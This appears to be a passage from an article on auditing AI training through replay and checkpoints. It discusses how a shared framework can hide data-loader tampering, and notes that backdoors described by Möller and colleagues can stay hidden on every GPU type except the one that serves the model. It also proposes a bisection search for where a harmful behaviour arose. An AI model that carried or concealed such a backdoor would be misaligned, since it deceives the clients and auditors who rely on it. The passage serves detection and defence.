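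Under most of these schemes, a replay also detects less tampering if both parties use the same framework, such as PyTorch. If the framework's data loader silently dropped certain texts, both parties would drop them and get the same weights. Only a second implementation of the data loading would reveal the problem. This is easier to write than a second set of matrix kernels because it involves little arithmetic.

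### Harmful behaviour after honest training

Even a full replay with independent software does not show that a model is safe to use. Training on ordinary data can produce harmful behaviour without anyone intending it, and an honest auditor's replay will reproduce that behaviour exactly. Clients still have to test what the model does, and they should do so on the type of GPU that will serve it, because the backdoors Möller and colleagues describe can stay hidden on every other type.

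If a test reveals a harmful behaviour, the checkpoints can help investigators find its origin. If the behaviour persisted once learned, they could test the middle checkpoint, continue with the half in which the behaviour appeared, and repeat. For Open-1B's 810 intervals, about ten tests would narrow the search to one interval of 100 steps. Because the data order is fixed, they could then examine the texts from those steps and replay the interval without the suspicious ones to see whether the behaviour still appears.
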